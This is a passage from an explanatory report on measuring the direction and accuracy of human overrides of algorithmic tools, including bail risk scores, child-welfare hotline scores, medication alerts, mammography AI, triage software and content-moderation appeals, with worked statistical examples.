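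This comparison avoids the problem of selective outcomes because it compares judges' decisions with their own earlier ones. If a judge considered the usual threshold right, the extra detentions departed from it for no good reason. Angelova and colleagues think the judges overreacted to a vivid event that was still on their minds. Judges who feared being the next to release someone who commits a violent crime would shift in the same direction. Under either explanation, the judges became harsher without new facts about the defendants to justify it.

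### Finding the threshold at the margin

An auditor can check whether a judge's usual threshold is too strict or too lenient by looking at the riskiest people the judge still releases. If a judge releases everyone with a risk of misconduct below 30%, the people just under that line should misbehave about 30% of the time. The marginal outcome test estimates this rate and compares it with the highest risk that law or agency policy allows. If the policy is to detain people only when their risk exceeds 50%, a marginal rate of 30% means the judge is too harsh.

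The test can also compare defendants whom the tool recommended releasing with those it recommended detaining. If judges are reluctant to go against the tool, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the marginal rate will be higher in the first group. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city probably are reluctant, because their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

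Average misconduct rates can't replace the marginal ones. In this invented example, a judge uses a 30% threshold for both groups:

| Tool's recommendation | Clearly below the threshold | At the threshold | Average misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 900 people at 10% | 100 people at 30% | 12% |
| Detain | 100 people at 20% | 100 people at 30% | 25% |

The judge applied the same standard to everyone. The averages differ because the first group contained more people who were obviously safe, not because the judge took far greater risks when overriding a detention recommendation. The 14% and 29% in the real data could differ for the same reason.

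Estimating the marginal rate again requires near-random assignment. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 112 misbehave (14.0%), and the more lenient judge releases 850, of whom 127 misbehave (14.9%). The extra 50 releases led to 15 more cases of misconduct, so the marginal rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%, even though the judges' average rates differ by less than one percentage point.

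That calculation assumes that the lenient judge released the same kinds of people as the strict one, plus 50 riskier ones. If the strict judge is also worse at spotting danger, some risky people will be among the 800, and the difference between the judges will make the marginal defendants look safer than they are. Real judges often break this assumption. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants released by lenient judges did not have higher misconduct rates than those released by strict ones, which suggests that the judges differed in skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar finding by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest people.

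The marginal outcome test measures the threshold, but poor skill can look like a different threshold in its results. The comparison at equal release rates measures skill but not the threshold, so the two methods complement each other.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In child protection, the lenient decision hides the outcome. If hotline staff send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation, a social worker visits and finds out whether the family needs help. If they screen the call out, nobody visits, and a mistake may surface only when someone calls again or a child comes to harm. The records therefore reveal needless investigations but few of the calls that staff wrongly screened out.

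A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to study errors in both directions. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses statistical models to predict whether a child will be the subject of another call or be placed outside the home. Staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement is at least 18, the tool flags the call for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

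For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool often showed incorrect scores. Researchers later recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. The corrected scores are only predictions, but they show whether each incorrect score was too high or too low.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared calls on which staff saw similar scores. If staff had followed the tool, they would have investigated the same share of calls whether the score was right or wrong. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of calls whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations appear to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

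Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They were about as likely to investigate calls with inflated scores as calls with accurate ones, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

The staff were probably worse at catching false flags than that last comparison suggests. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. The false flags seem to have made an investigation more likely, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' strict test of significance, because only 41 calls had a false flag. Another 1,958 calls lacked a flag they should have had, and staff investigated them about as often as calls that were correctly flagged.

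Fogliato and colleagues also compared calls with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was accurate. Perfect correction would have made the odds equal, so the gap could mean that staff overcorrected. However, the errors were not random, and the calls with scores that were too low seem to have been riskier than even their corrected scores implied. Families in those cases were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. When the displayed score was too high, the odds of an investigation were about 19% higher, which could reflect a slight tendency to follow the tool.

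Staff probably had better information for correcting low scores than high ones. They could still open the county's records, and a long family history would have looked wrong next to a low score. The rules may have mattered too, since staff needed approval to dismiss a flagged call but not to investigate an unflagged one. A general lean towards investigating could also make staff look good at correcting low scores and bad at correcting high ones, but on its own it would have sent them to many families who needed no help, and the opposite happened.

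The hotline also had limited capacity, which kept the overall investigation rate fairly stable. Leaning towards investigating some families therefore meant investigating fewer others, and the total can hide both changes. Selecting the same number of calls by displayed score alone would have sent 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls for investigation. Staff investigated 62% and 53%, respectively, so they leaned towards leniency in the first group and towards investigation in the second, with no net lean overall.

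Maryland judges were better at correcting errors in the other direction, according to a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that both Allegheny papers cite. The judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. For violent offences, they tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were too high. The Allegheny staff's greater success with low scores may therefore be due more to the records they could check than to a general habit among reviewers.

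## Clinical decision support: dismissed alerts and two-way readings

Allegheny's hotline staff could correct scores that were too high or too low, but a doctor who receives a medication alert can disagree with the software only by overriding the alert. When the doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against a database of rules about doses, allergies, drug interactions, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if the order breaks a rule. The doctor can follow the warning by changing or cancelling the order, or override it by going ahead.

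Alert records are therefore one-way logs, in which every override is a decision to go ahead with a drug. A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are too permissive, because the alerts may be wrong. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that graders considered only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. The news site EHRIntelligence describes a later study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where doctors overrode alerts more often but a smaller share of their overrides was inappropriate. They overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose because of a patient's kidney function, and experts judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, mostly because only 12.5% of the alerts were appropriate.

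### How experts grade overrides

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. The research teams typically wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and clinical experience, and revised them until everyone agreed. Graders, usually pharmacists or doctors, then used the patient's chart and the prescriber's stated reason to decide whether each override met the criteria. Overriding an allergy alert might be appropriate, for example, if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

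Average override rates in the studies ran from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that graders considered appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. The type of alert accounts for some of this variation:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
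| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Some results fall outside these wide ranges. One study that Poly and colleagues list found that only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate.

Their review also includes a study by Nanji and colleagues (2018), which covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and graders judged about 60% of all the overrides they examined appropriate. The rate varied widely by type of alert. Graders approved 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, 82.5% for suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list, 62% for interaction alerts, 26.4% for age-based suggestions and 2.2% for kidney-based suggestions. The simple average of those six rates is 61%, which suggests that graders examined similar numbers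 of each type. If so, the overall 60% is the rate for their sample and not for the hospital's overrides as a whole.

The share of appropriate overrides can also change when the software changes. Two of the reviewed studies took place in intensive care units at the same Boston hospital, before and after it replaced its own alert system with a commercial one. The share of kidney alert overrides that were appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%. The hospital had tailored its old kidney alerts to be as specific as possible, whereas half of the overrides in the new system were of alerts about electrolytes, such as potassium, that made little clinical difference, so the doctors' decisions had probably not improved by that much.

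### Four outcomes of an alert

Grading only the overrides leaves out doctors who followed a bad alert. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* summarises a framework by McCoy and colleagues that covers both following and overriding alerts. Graders judge separately whether the alert and the doctor's response were appropriate. An alert is a success if it was relevant and the doctor responded well. Ignoring a relevant alert is non-adherence, and dismissing an irrelevant one is a justified override. A harmful or needless change made because of an irrelevant alert is an unintended adverse consequence.

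Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) used the framework in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts came from fixed rules and appeared as text that doctors could ignore without clicking anything.

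| | Doctor went ahead | Doctor followed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 (non-adherence) | 13 (success) |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 (justified override) | 8 (unintended consequence) |

In another six cases, the graders could not decide whether the response was appropriate. In the 376 cases they could settle, doctors went ahead 355 times and should have done so 348 times. The directional bias was therefore seven cases towards going ahead, or about 2%, although the override rate of 92.9% looks extremely permissive.

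Patients can be at risk even when the net bias is small. The doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and wrongly followed only eight of the 348 irrelevant ones. Their signal detection criterion *c* was about +1, which indicates a strong tendency to dismiss alerts. That tendency is reasonable when 93% of alerts are irrelevant, but each wrong override may matter far more than a needless change to an order. An auditor should report the error rate in each direction as well as the net figure.

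Park and colleagues chose to study 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and they left out drug interactions. Their override rate is therefore probably higher than the rate in a random sample of the hospital's alerts.

### When the first click is not the final decision

An earlier study of the same hospital, which used only the log, found an override rate of 61.9%. The rates differ partly because Park and colleagues also counted an override when a doctor dropped an order after an alert and then placed the same order for the same patient within 48 hours. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, but the published counts imply that doctors eventually went ahead in at least 155 of those 182 cases.

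These repeat orders also suggest that doctors could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones quite well, though they did so a day or two after the log stopped tracking their decisions. Of the alerts logged as followed, doctors later reversed themselves on at least 154 of the 168 irrelevant ones and apparently only one of the 14 relevant ones. Without these reversals, the log shows similar shares of relevant alerts among those overridden (7%) and those followed (7.7%), which makes doctors seem unable to tell them apart.

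McCoy and colleagues found the reverse problem when they tested their framework on 487 alerts about patients with sudden kidney injury. Doctors at first dismissed 400 of the alerts (82%), HealthExec reports, but changed or stopped 228 of the drugs (47% of all 487) within 24 hours. Graders considered 80% of the alerts appropriate and only 17% of the responses inappropriate. Many doctors had probably waited before acting, but someone who saw only the clicks would conclude that they had ignored hundreds of good warnings.

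Medication logs can therefore overcount or undercount overrides. An auditor should record what happened to the order over the next two days, as well as which button the doctor pressed.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many excessive or irrelevant alerts that they stop reading any of them carefully. But clinicians who read the alerts and accept too much risk will also override many of them, and both groups look the same in a one-way log.

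Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue itself. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of it, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The reviews most often reported the number of alerts, the override rate and the acceptance rate. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

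Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should produce similarly high override rates for every type of alert. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably still choosing which alerts to override. In the second intensive-care study in Boston, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about older patients. They may still have learned to dismiss kidney alerts on sight, though. Comparing override rates between types would not reveal this kind of fatigue, because it is confined to one type.

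Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is better than the override rate because it accounts for whether the alerts deserved attention, but it can still mislead if the alerts change. Suppose a doctor overrides all 100 alerts in a month, and 90 are irrelevant, so 90% of the responses are appropriate. The hospital then removes 45 of the irrelevant alerts. If the doctor overrides all the remaining 55, the appropriate share drops to 82% (45 ÷ 55), although the doctor's behaviour has not changed. The comparison is only fair between months in which a similar share of alerts was relevant.

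### How far to trust the graders

Studies usually report how well graders agree using Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Poly and colleagues report very high values, from 0.79 to 0.97. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate.

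A low kappa is partly a result of lopsided data. If two graders each call 6% of responses inappropriate, they would agree on 89% of cases by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.28 corresponds to agreement on about 92%. But when one grader calls a response inappropriate, the other would agree only about a third of the time, and those are the cases an auditor most needs to get right. The Seoul team settled its disagreements by discussion, which gives a single answer for each case but doesn't show that a different team would have reached it.

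Graders who apply the same written criteria tend to agree even if the criteria are poor, so high agreement doesn't show that their judgments are right. Many criteria give credit for a stated plan, and graders often accept "will monitor", one of the most common reasons that doctors give. But a busy doctor can choose it from a menu without planning to monitor anything. Some logs contain no reason at all. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covered 4.4 million alerts in Saudi Arabia. Clinicians overrode 95% of them, and 37.7% had no recorded reason.

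Graders normally see what the doctor decided, and this may influence them. In Seoul, a grader who saw in the chart that a doctor had placed the same order again might have concluded that the alert was unimportant. Some of the doctors' apparent skill at recognising irrelevant alerts would then have come from graders deferring to them. Hindsight can push grades the other way. If an override carried a 3% risk of harm that was worth taking, a grader who knows that the patient was harmed may still call it a mistake.

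Harm to patients offers a partial check on the grades. In the second Boston study, reviewers looked for harm from the drugs without knowing how the graders had rated each override. They found definite or possible harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This difference is good evidence that the grades reflected real danger, though the two measures overlapped because graders considered the patient's QT interval (a measurement of heart rhythm) before the drug, and a very long QT interval afterwards counted as harm.

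Graders also have thresholds, which depend on what they expect to see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which radiologists read 758 breast X-ray examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59%, whereas the radiologists who had read the same examinations during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, had flagged 34%. Some of that gap may reflect differences between individual radiologists, but a grader who expects many mistakes could become stricter in the same way. In the outpatient study by Cho and colleagues, the graders knew they might be reviewing doctors who often overrode alerts.

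### The errors that nobody graded

Even perfect grading of overrides would leave two gaps. One is the alerts that doctors followed, which would remain ungraded. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, 40% of which the prescribers accepted. The researchers graded 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and considered 68.2% of them appropriate, but they did not grade the accepted alerts.

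If that rate held for all of the roughly 14,900 overrides, about 4,750 of them were wrong, and each of those errors let a prescription go ahead. Whether the prescribers were too permissive overall depends on how many of the roughly 9,900 accepted alerts they should have dismissed. If that share was 48%, the directional bias would be zero, because the two kinds of error would be equally common. A lower share would mean the prescribers were too permissive, and a higher one that they were too cautious. The hospitals had screened out unimportant alerts, so the actual share may be below 48%. In Seoul, though, more than 90% of the alerts were irrelevant.

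The other gap is dangerous orders that raised no alert. If a doctor notices the danger and changes the order, the doctor has in effect overridden the software towards caution. If nobody notices, the patient gets the drug. The log records neither event, so an auditor can measure bias only among orders that triggered an alert. To close this gap, the auditor would also need to grade a sample of orders without alerts.

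### AI warnings and "normal" tags in German breast screening

Software that classifies every case, instead of warning about a few, can log overrides in both directions. The log then includes cases in which reviewers suspected something the AI had not, and often what they found.

Germany's breast-screening programme provides a large record of this kind. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the images with a senior colleague at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a deep-learning system at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Their study included 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the system's viewer.

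The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they started reading. For the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total, the AI gave a warning only if a radiologist using the viewer had already judged the images unsuspicious. The warning marked the area of concern, and the radiologist chose whether to accept or reject it.

| AI output and readers' response | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
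|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, reader accepted it | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Warning, reader refused it | 1,156 | Not reported | Not yet known |
| "Normal" tag, readers sent it to consensus | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| "Normal" tag, readers did not | 146,859 | None | Not yet known |

As in the moderation example at the start, counts and rates point in opposite directions. By count, 87% of the disagreements were towards caution, because the AI tagged so many examinations as normal. By rate, radiologists rejected 52% of the warnings and sent only 5.2% of the "normal" examinations to consensus. The 52% needs careful interpretation because the warnings went only to radiologists who had just decided that they saw nothing suspicious. No warning appeared when a radiologist was already suspicious, so the log leaves out the easy agreements that would have lowered the rate.

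The 5.2% isn't quite an override rate either, because for more than half of the women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other may have requested the consensus conference without seeing the tag. In the study's comparison group, where neither radiologist used the viewer, they sent almost the same share (5.1%) of the examinations that the AI had classed as normal to consensus. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But most of the 8,032 referrals seem to reflect ordinary suspicion that would have arisen anyway, rather than a reaction against the AI.

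### What each kind of disagreement found

The 1,905 recalls from "normal" examinations found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women, compared with one for every 2.7 women recalled after accepted warnings. If readers had referred none of the "normal" examinations, 1,885 women would have avoided a needless recall and 20 cancers would have been missed at that screening. As a group, those recalls were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would accept that ratio, which could not have been calculated from an alert log.

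It is still uncertain how many cancers readers missed by refusing warnings, because most of the women concerned had no further tests. The outcome data are therefore selective in the same way as those in bail records. If the refused warnings had been correct as often as the accepted ones (19%), readers would have missed about 220 cancers. The true figure is probably much lower, because readers looked at those images again before refusing the warnings. But even a rate of 2% would mean 23 missed cancers, more than readers found by doubting the "normal" tags.

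Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see who develops cancer. Even that won't fully settle whether readers were right to dismiss a warning. Of the 204 cancers that readers found after accepting a warning, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early stage, and some cancers of that kind would never have caused harm. A reader who dismissed a warning about one of those may have spared a woman unnecessary treatment.

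The log didn't capture every disagreement. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom feature they wanted and didn't work smoothly with colleagues' software. Switching also meant they avoided any warning the AI would have given. An auditor who looks only at accepted and refused warnings would miss this bypass.

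### Consensus meetings on scans flagged only by AI

A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD treated the AI as a third reader. Two radiologists and the AI each read the X-rays of 54,991 women independently, and any examination that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion among radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what happened next:

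| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 3 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The consensus group recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the examination as when only the AI had. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many detected cancers from a third as many recalls. The pattern was the same for examinations with two flags. When both flags came from radiologists, the group recalled 57% of the women, and nine cancers were detected. When one flag came from a radiologist and the other from the AI, it recalled 39%, and 61 cancers were detected.

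AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' view that the radiologists relied on a flag to a different degree depending on whether a radiologist or the AI had raised it. The researchers add that the images flagged by the AI may have contained signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. A group that finds nothing in a marked area has a reason to dismiss the flag whoever raised it, so the dismissals don't by themselves show that the radiologists trusted each other too much and the AI too little.

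The cancer rates among recalled women don't show which explanation is right, because they are averages, like the misconduct rates among released defendants. Suppose the AI flagged a few fairly obvious cancers and many harmless shadows. A group that applied the same threshold to every flag, whatever its source, would recall few of the women the AI flagged and find cancer in many of those it recalled. The rates would look like distrust of the AI even if the radiologists didn't know where the flags came from. A better test would hide the source of each flag from a random half of the meetings. A smaller gap in recall rates at those meetings would show that knowing the source had influenced decisions.

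The Swedish data also show the direction in which radiologists overrode the AI. The AI flagged 3,002 examinations, and the radiologists declined to recall 2,272 of those women (76%). It did not flag the other 51,989, and they recalled 623 of those women (1.2%), finding 18 cancers. Overall, they recalled 1,649 fewer women than the AI had flagged. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the trial used the AI's flag to start a discussion, not to recommend a recall. Radiologists also declined to recall 86% of the women whom only one of their colleagues had flagged.

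Measured against the cancers they found, the radiologists' final decisions leaned towards recall. They recalled about 1,350 women, of whom 235 had cancer, so the net excess of recalls was roughly 1,100 minus the number of cancers they missed. Screening programmes deliberately accept extra recalls because a missed cancer does more harm than an extra test. A two-way log can therefore contain mostly lenient overrides of the AI even though the final decisions are cautious. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers will look for missed cancers once enough time has passed, and those results should show whether the radiologists dismissed too many of the AI's flags.

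### Nurses who change triage levels

Emergency departments use triage levels to decide who needs care first. On the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least, so a nurse who raises a patient's urgency lowers the number. With electronic triage software, nurses enter the patient's complaint and other findings, and the software suggests a level that the nurses can change in either direction. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* describes one such tool, which lets nurses explain an override with phrases such as "impression of higher acuity", which gives the direction of the change but not what the nurse noticed.

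Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 adult patients at one emergency department. Nurses changed the urgency level assigned by the computer for 19,566 of them (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one.

Some of that lean may come from the rules. When a patient's pain score doesn't match how ill they look, guidance from the Canadian health authority Southern Health lets nurses lower the urgency by only one level, but they may raise it as far as they think necessary if they suspect a threat to life or limb. The software also has known gaps. A temperature of 37.5°C can count as a fever in a frail older person, but the software's threshold is 38°C, so a nurse who follows the clinical guidance has to override it. Many such upward overrides would be corrections, and changing the threshold would remove the need for them.

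The patients' outcomes suggest that the nurses had useful information. Among patients whose level the nurses changed, those the nurses placed at levels 4 and 5 had fewer hospital admissions, intensive-care consultations and deaths than those the computer had placed there. Those the nurses placed at levels 1 and 2 had at least as many of these outcomes as those the computer had placed there. No similar evidence supported the federal probation officers' upward overrides.

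That is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that the nurses raised the right number of patients. The comparison includes only patients whose rating a nurse changed, and many of those the computer had put at levels 1 and 2 presumably looked less ill than it suggested. That makes them an easier comparison than all the patients at those levels. To look for an upward bias, an auditor would compare the patients whom nurses raised to level 2 with those whom the computer placed at level 2 and the nurses left there. If the raised patients were much less likely to need urgent care, the nurses were raising too many.

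The urgency level can also affect the outcome, as supervision can for people on probation. Doctors see a patient at level 2 sooner, which may prevent a death but may also make an intensive-care consultation more likely. A fairer test would use outcomes that depend less on waiting time, such as a diagnosis already present on arrival.

These results come from a tool with fixed rules, but newer tools estimate risk with machine learning. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* describes one that estimates probabilities from what the nurse enters and the medical problems in the patient's electronic record, then uses them to recommend a triage level from 1 to 5. Because this tool already uses the patient's history, an override is less likely to rest on that history and more likely to rest on what the nurse can see at the bedside.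 The upward lean could shrink or disappear with such a tool, so a hospital that adopts one would need to measure the direction of overrides again.

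## Content moderation appeals: records chosen by the people who complain

Appeal reviewers on a social media platform see only the decisions that somebody complained about, whereas a triage nurse assesses every patient who arrives. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users a right to complain and requires platforms to publish the results, so the records of these appeals are very large.

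### From the first decision to an outside ruling

Suppose an automated classifier removes a photo from a platform. The platform must give reasons, and the user who posted it can complain to the platform, which reviews its own decision. If the platform upholds the removal, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, whose rulings do not bind the platform.

If a classifier leaves a photo up, the person who posted it has nothing to appeal, but someone who reported it can challenge the platform's refusal to act, first with the platform and then with an outside body. If an appeal changes anything, it therefore restores content when the poster filed it and restricts content when a reporter did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to count the two kinds of complaint separately and to state how many new restrictions they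 imposed because of a complaint.

A reversal is an override of an AI system only if the system made the first decision, and outsiders often can't tell whether it did. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Other platforms' records are less clear. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025 with their entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual, yet recorded acting on almost all of the content the day it appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

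### When only one side complains

On some platforms, nearly all appeals come from users contesting decisions about their own content or accounts. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that the blogging platform Tumblr granted 3,255 of these appeals and rejected 2,960 in the first half of 2025. It rejected two appeals from people who had reported someone else's content and granted none. Another 159 submissions in that category were invalid, mostly because they did not concern an earlier report. In the next six months, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, Tumblr granted one reporter's appeal and rejected eight.

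Any group of reviewers handling Tumblr's appeals would have produced a similarly extreme lean toward permissive reversals. In an invented example, a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and wrongly leaves up another 1,000. Authors appeal 400 of the wrong removals, and reporters appeal 10 of the posts wrongly left up. The reviewers correct 80% of the appealed errors of each kind, so they restore 320 posts and remove eight. Almost 98% of their reversals are permissive, even though they corrected both kinds of error at the same rate.

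Among the appealed posts, the correct net movement was 390 posts towards permissiveness (400 − 10), but the reviewers moved only 312 (320 − 8). Their directional bias was therefore 78 posts towards caution, although their reversals suggest a bias towards permissiveness. If they had received appeals only from the posts' authors, the record would have been a one-way log, like the dismissed medication alerts. YouTube's published appeals total is also one-way, because Google counts only users' appeals against video removals.

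People who lose a post or an account have a clear reason to appeal. People who report content may care less about the result, or may struggle to find out how to challenge it. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and contesting decisions did not comply with the law. Redesigning those tools could change the direction of a platform's reversals even if its classifier and reviewers stayed the same.

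### What a reversal rate leaves out

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the law's first two years. Most reversals probably restored content, because the Commission describes the appeals as challenges to decisions that affected users' own content or accounts, but the figure doesn't separate reversals that restored content from those that restricted it. It also doesn't show whether the reversals were right, or how many of the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong.

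More detailed figures arrived in early 2026. Platforms had to publish their first reports in a common format by the end of February (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for July to December 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

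The reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Maynard's totals do not separate restorations from new restrictions, and the differences between platforms could come from the original decisions, the reviewers or the complainants. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months. If so many of its complaints were unfounded, its low reversal rate is weak evidence of the quality of its removals.

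According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), 71% of the appeals Google Shopping closed in the first half of 2025 succeeded. But users had appealed fewer than 0.07% of its automated decisions, so the successful appeals overturned fewer than 0.05% of those decisions. Neither the 71% nor the 0.05% is the system's error rate, because the first covers only decisions that users chose to appeal and the second treats every unappealed decision as correct.

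If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, the reversal rate and the error rate are related as follows:

*Odds that an appealed decision was wrong = odds that any decision was wrong × (appeal rate for wrong decisions ÷ appeal rate for right decisions)*

If 30% of appealed decisions are reversed and people appeal wrong decisions twice as often as right ones, the error rate across all decisions is about 18%. If they appeal wrong decisions 20 times as often, it is about 2%. An appeals log isn't enough to determine which estimate is closer, because it doesn't record how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong.

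### Automated errors in each direction

The common format also asks platforms for the precision and recall of their automated systems. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violating content that the system caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures, and the last two columns below convert them into wrong removals and missed violations for every 1,000 correct removals.

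| Platform | Precision | Recall | Wrong removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 42 | 923 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 31 | 370 |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 20 | 149 |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 42 | 75 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 25 | 66 |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 64 | 53 |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 2 | 14 |

If these figures are right, every system except Snapchat's has more missed violations than wrongful removals. Correcting all of Facebook's errors would add a net total of about 880 removals for every 1,000 correct ones. In an appeals log made up mostly of authors' complaints, overrides would instead restore more posts than they removed.

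The figures may be unreliable because the platforms calculated them themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' data. Recall is especially doubtful because it depends on how hard a platform looked for the violations it missed. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean its system missed about 666 violations for each one it caught. Yet Google reports that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube. YouTube may have counted only removals that involved no human reviewer.

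Overall accuracy is even less useful for measuring direction. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, alongside 52% recall. Both can be true if violations are so rare that a system could leave nearly everything up and still be right almost every time.

### An outside body that hears both kinds of appeal

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* is a rare record of outside rulings in both directions. The Centre is a certified dispute body that takes users' complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for free. Its staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights.

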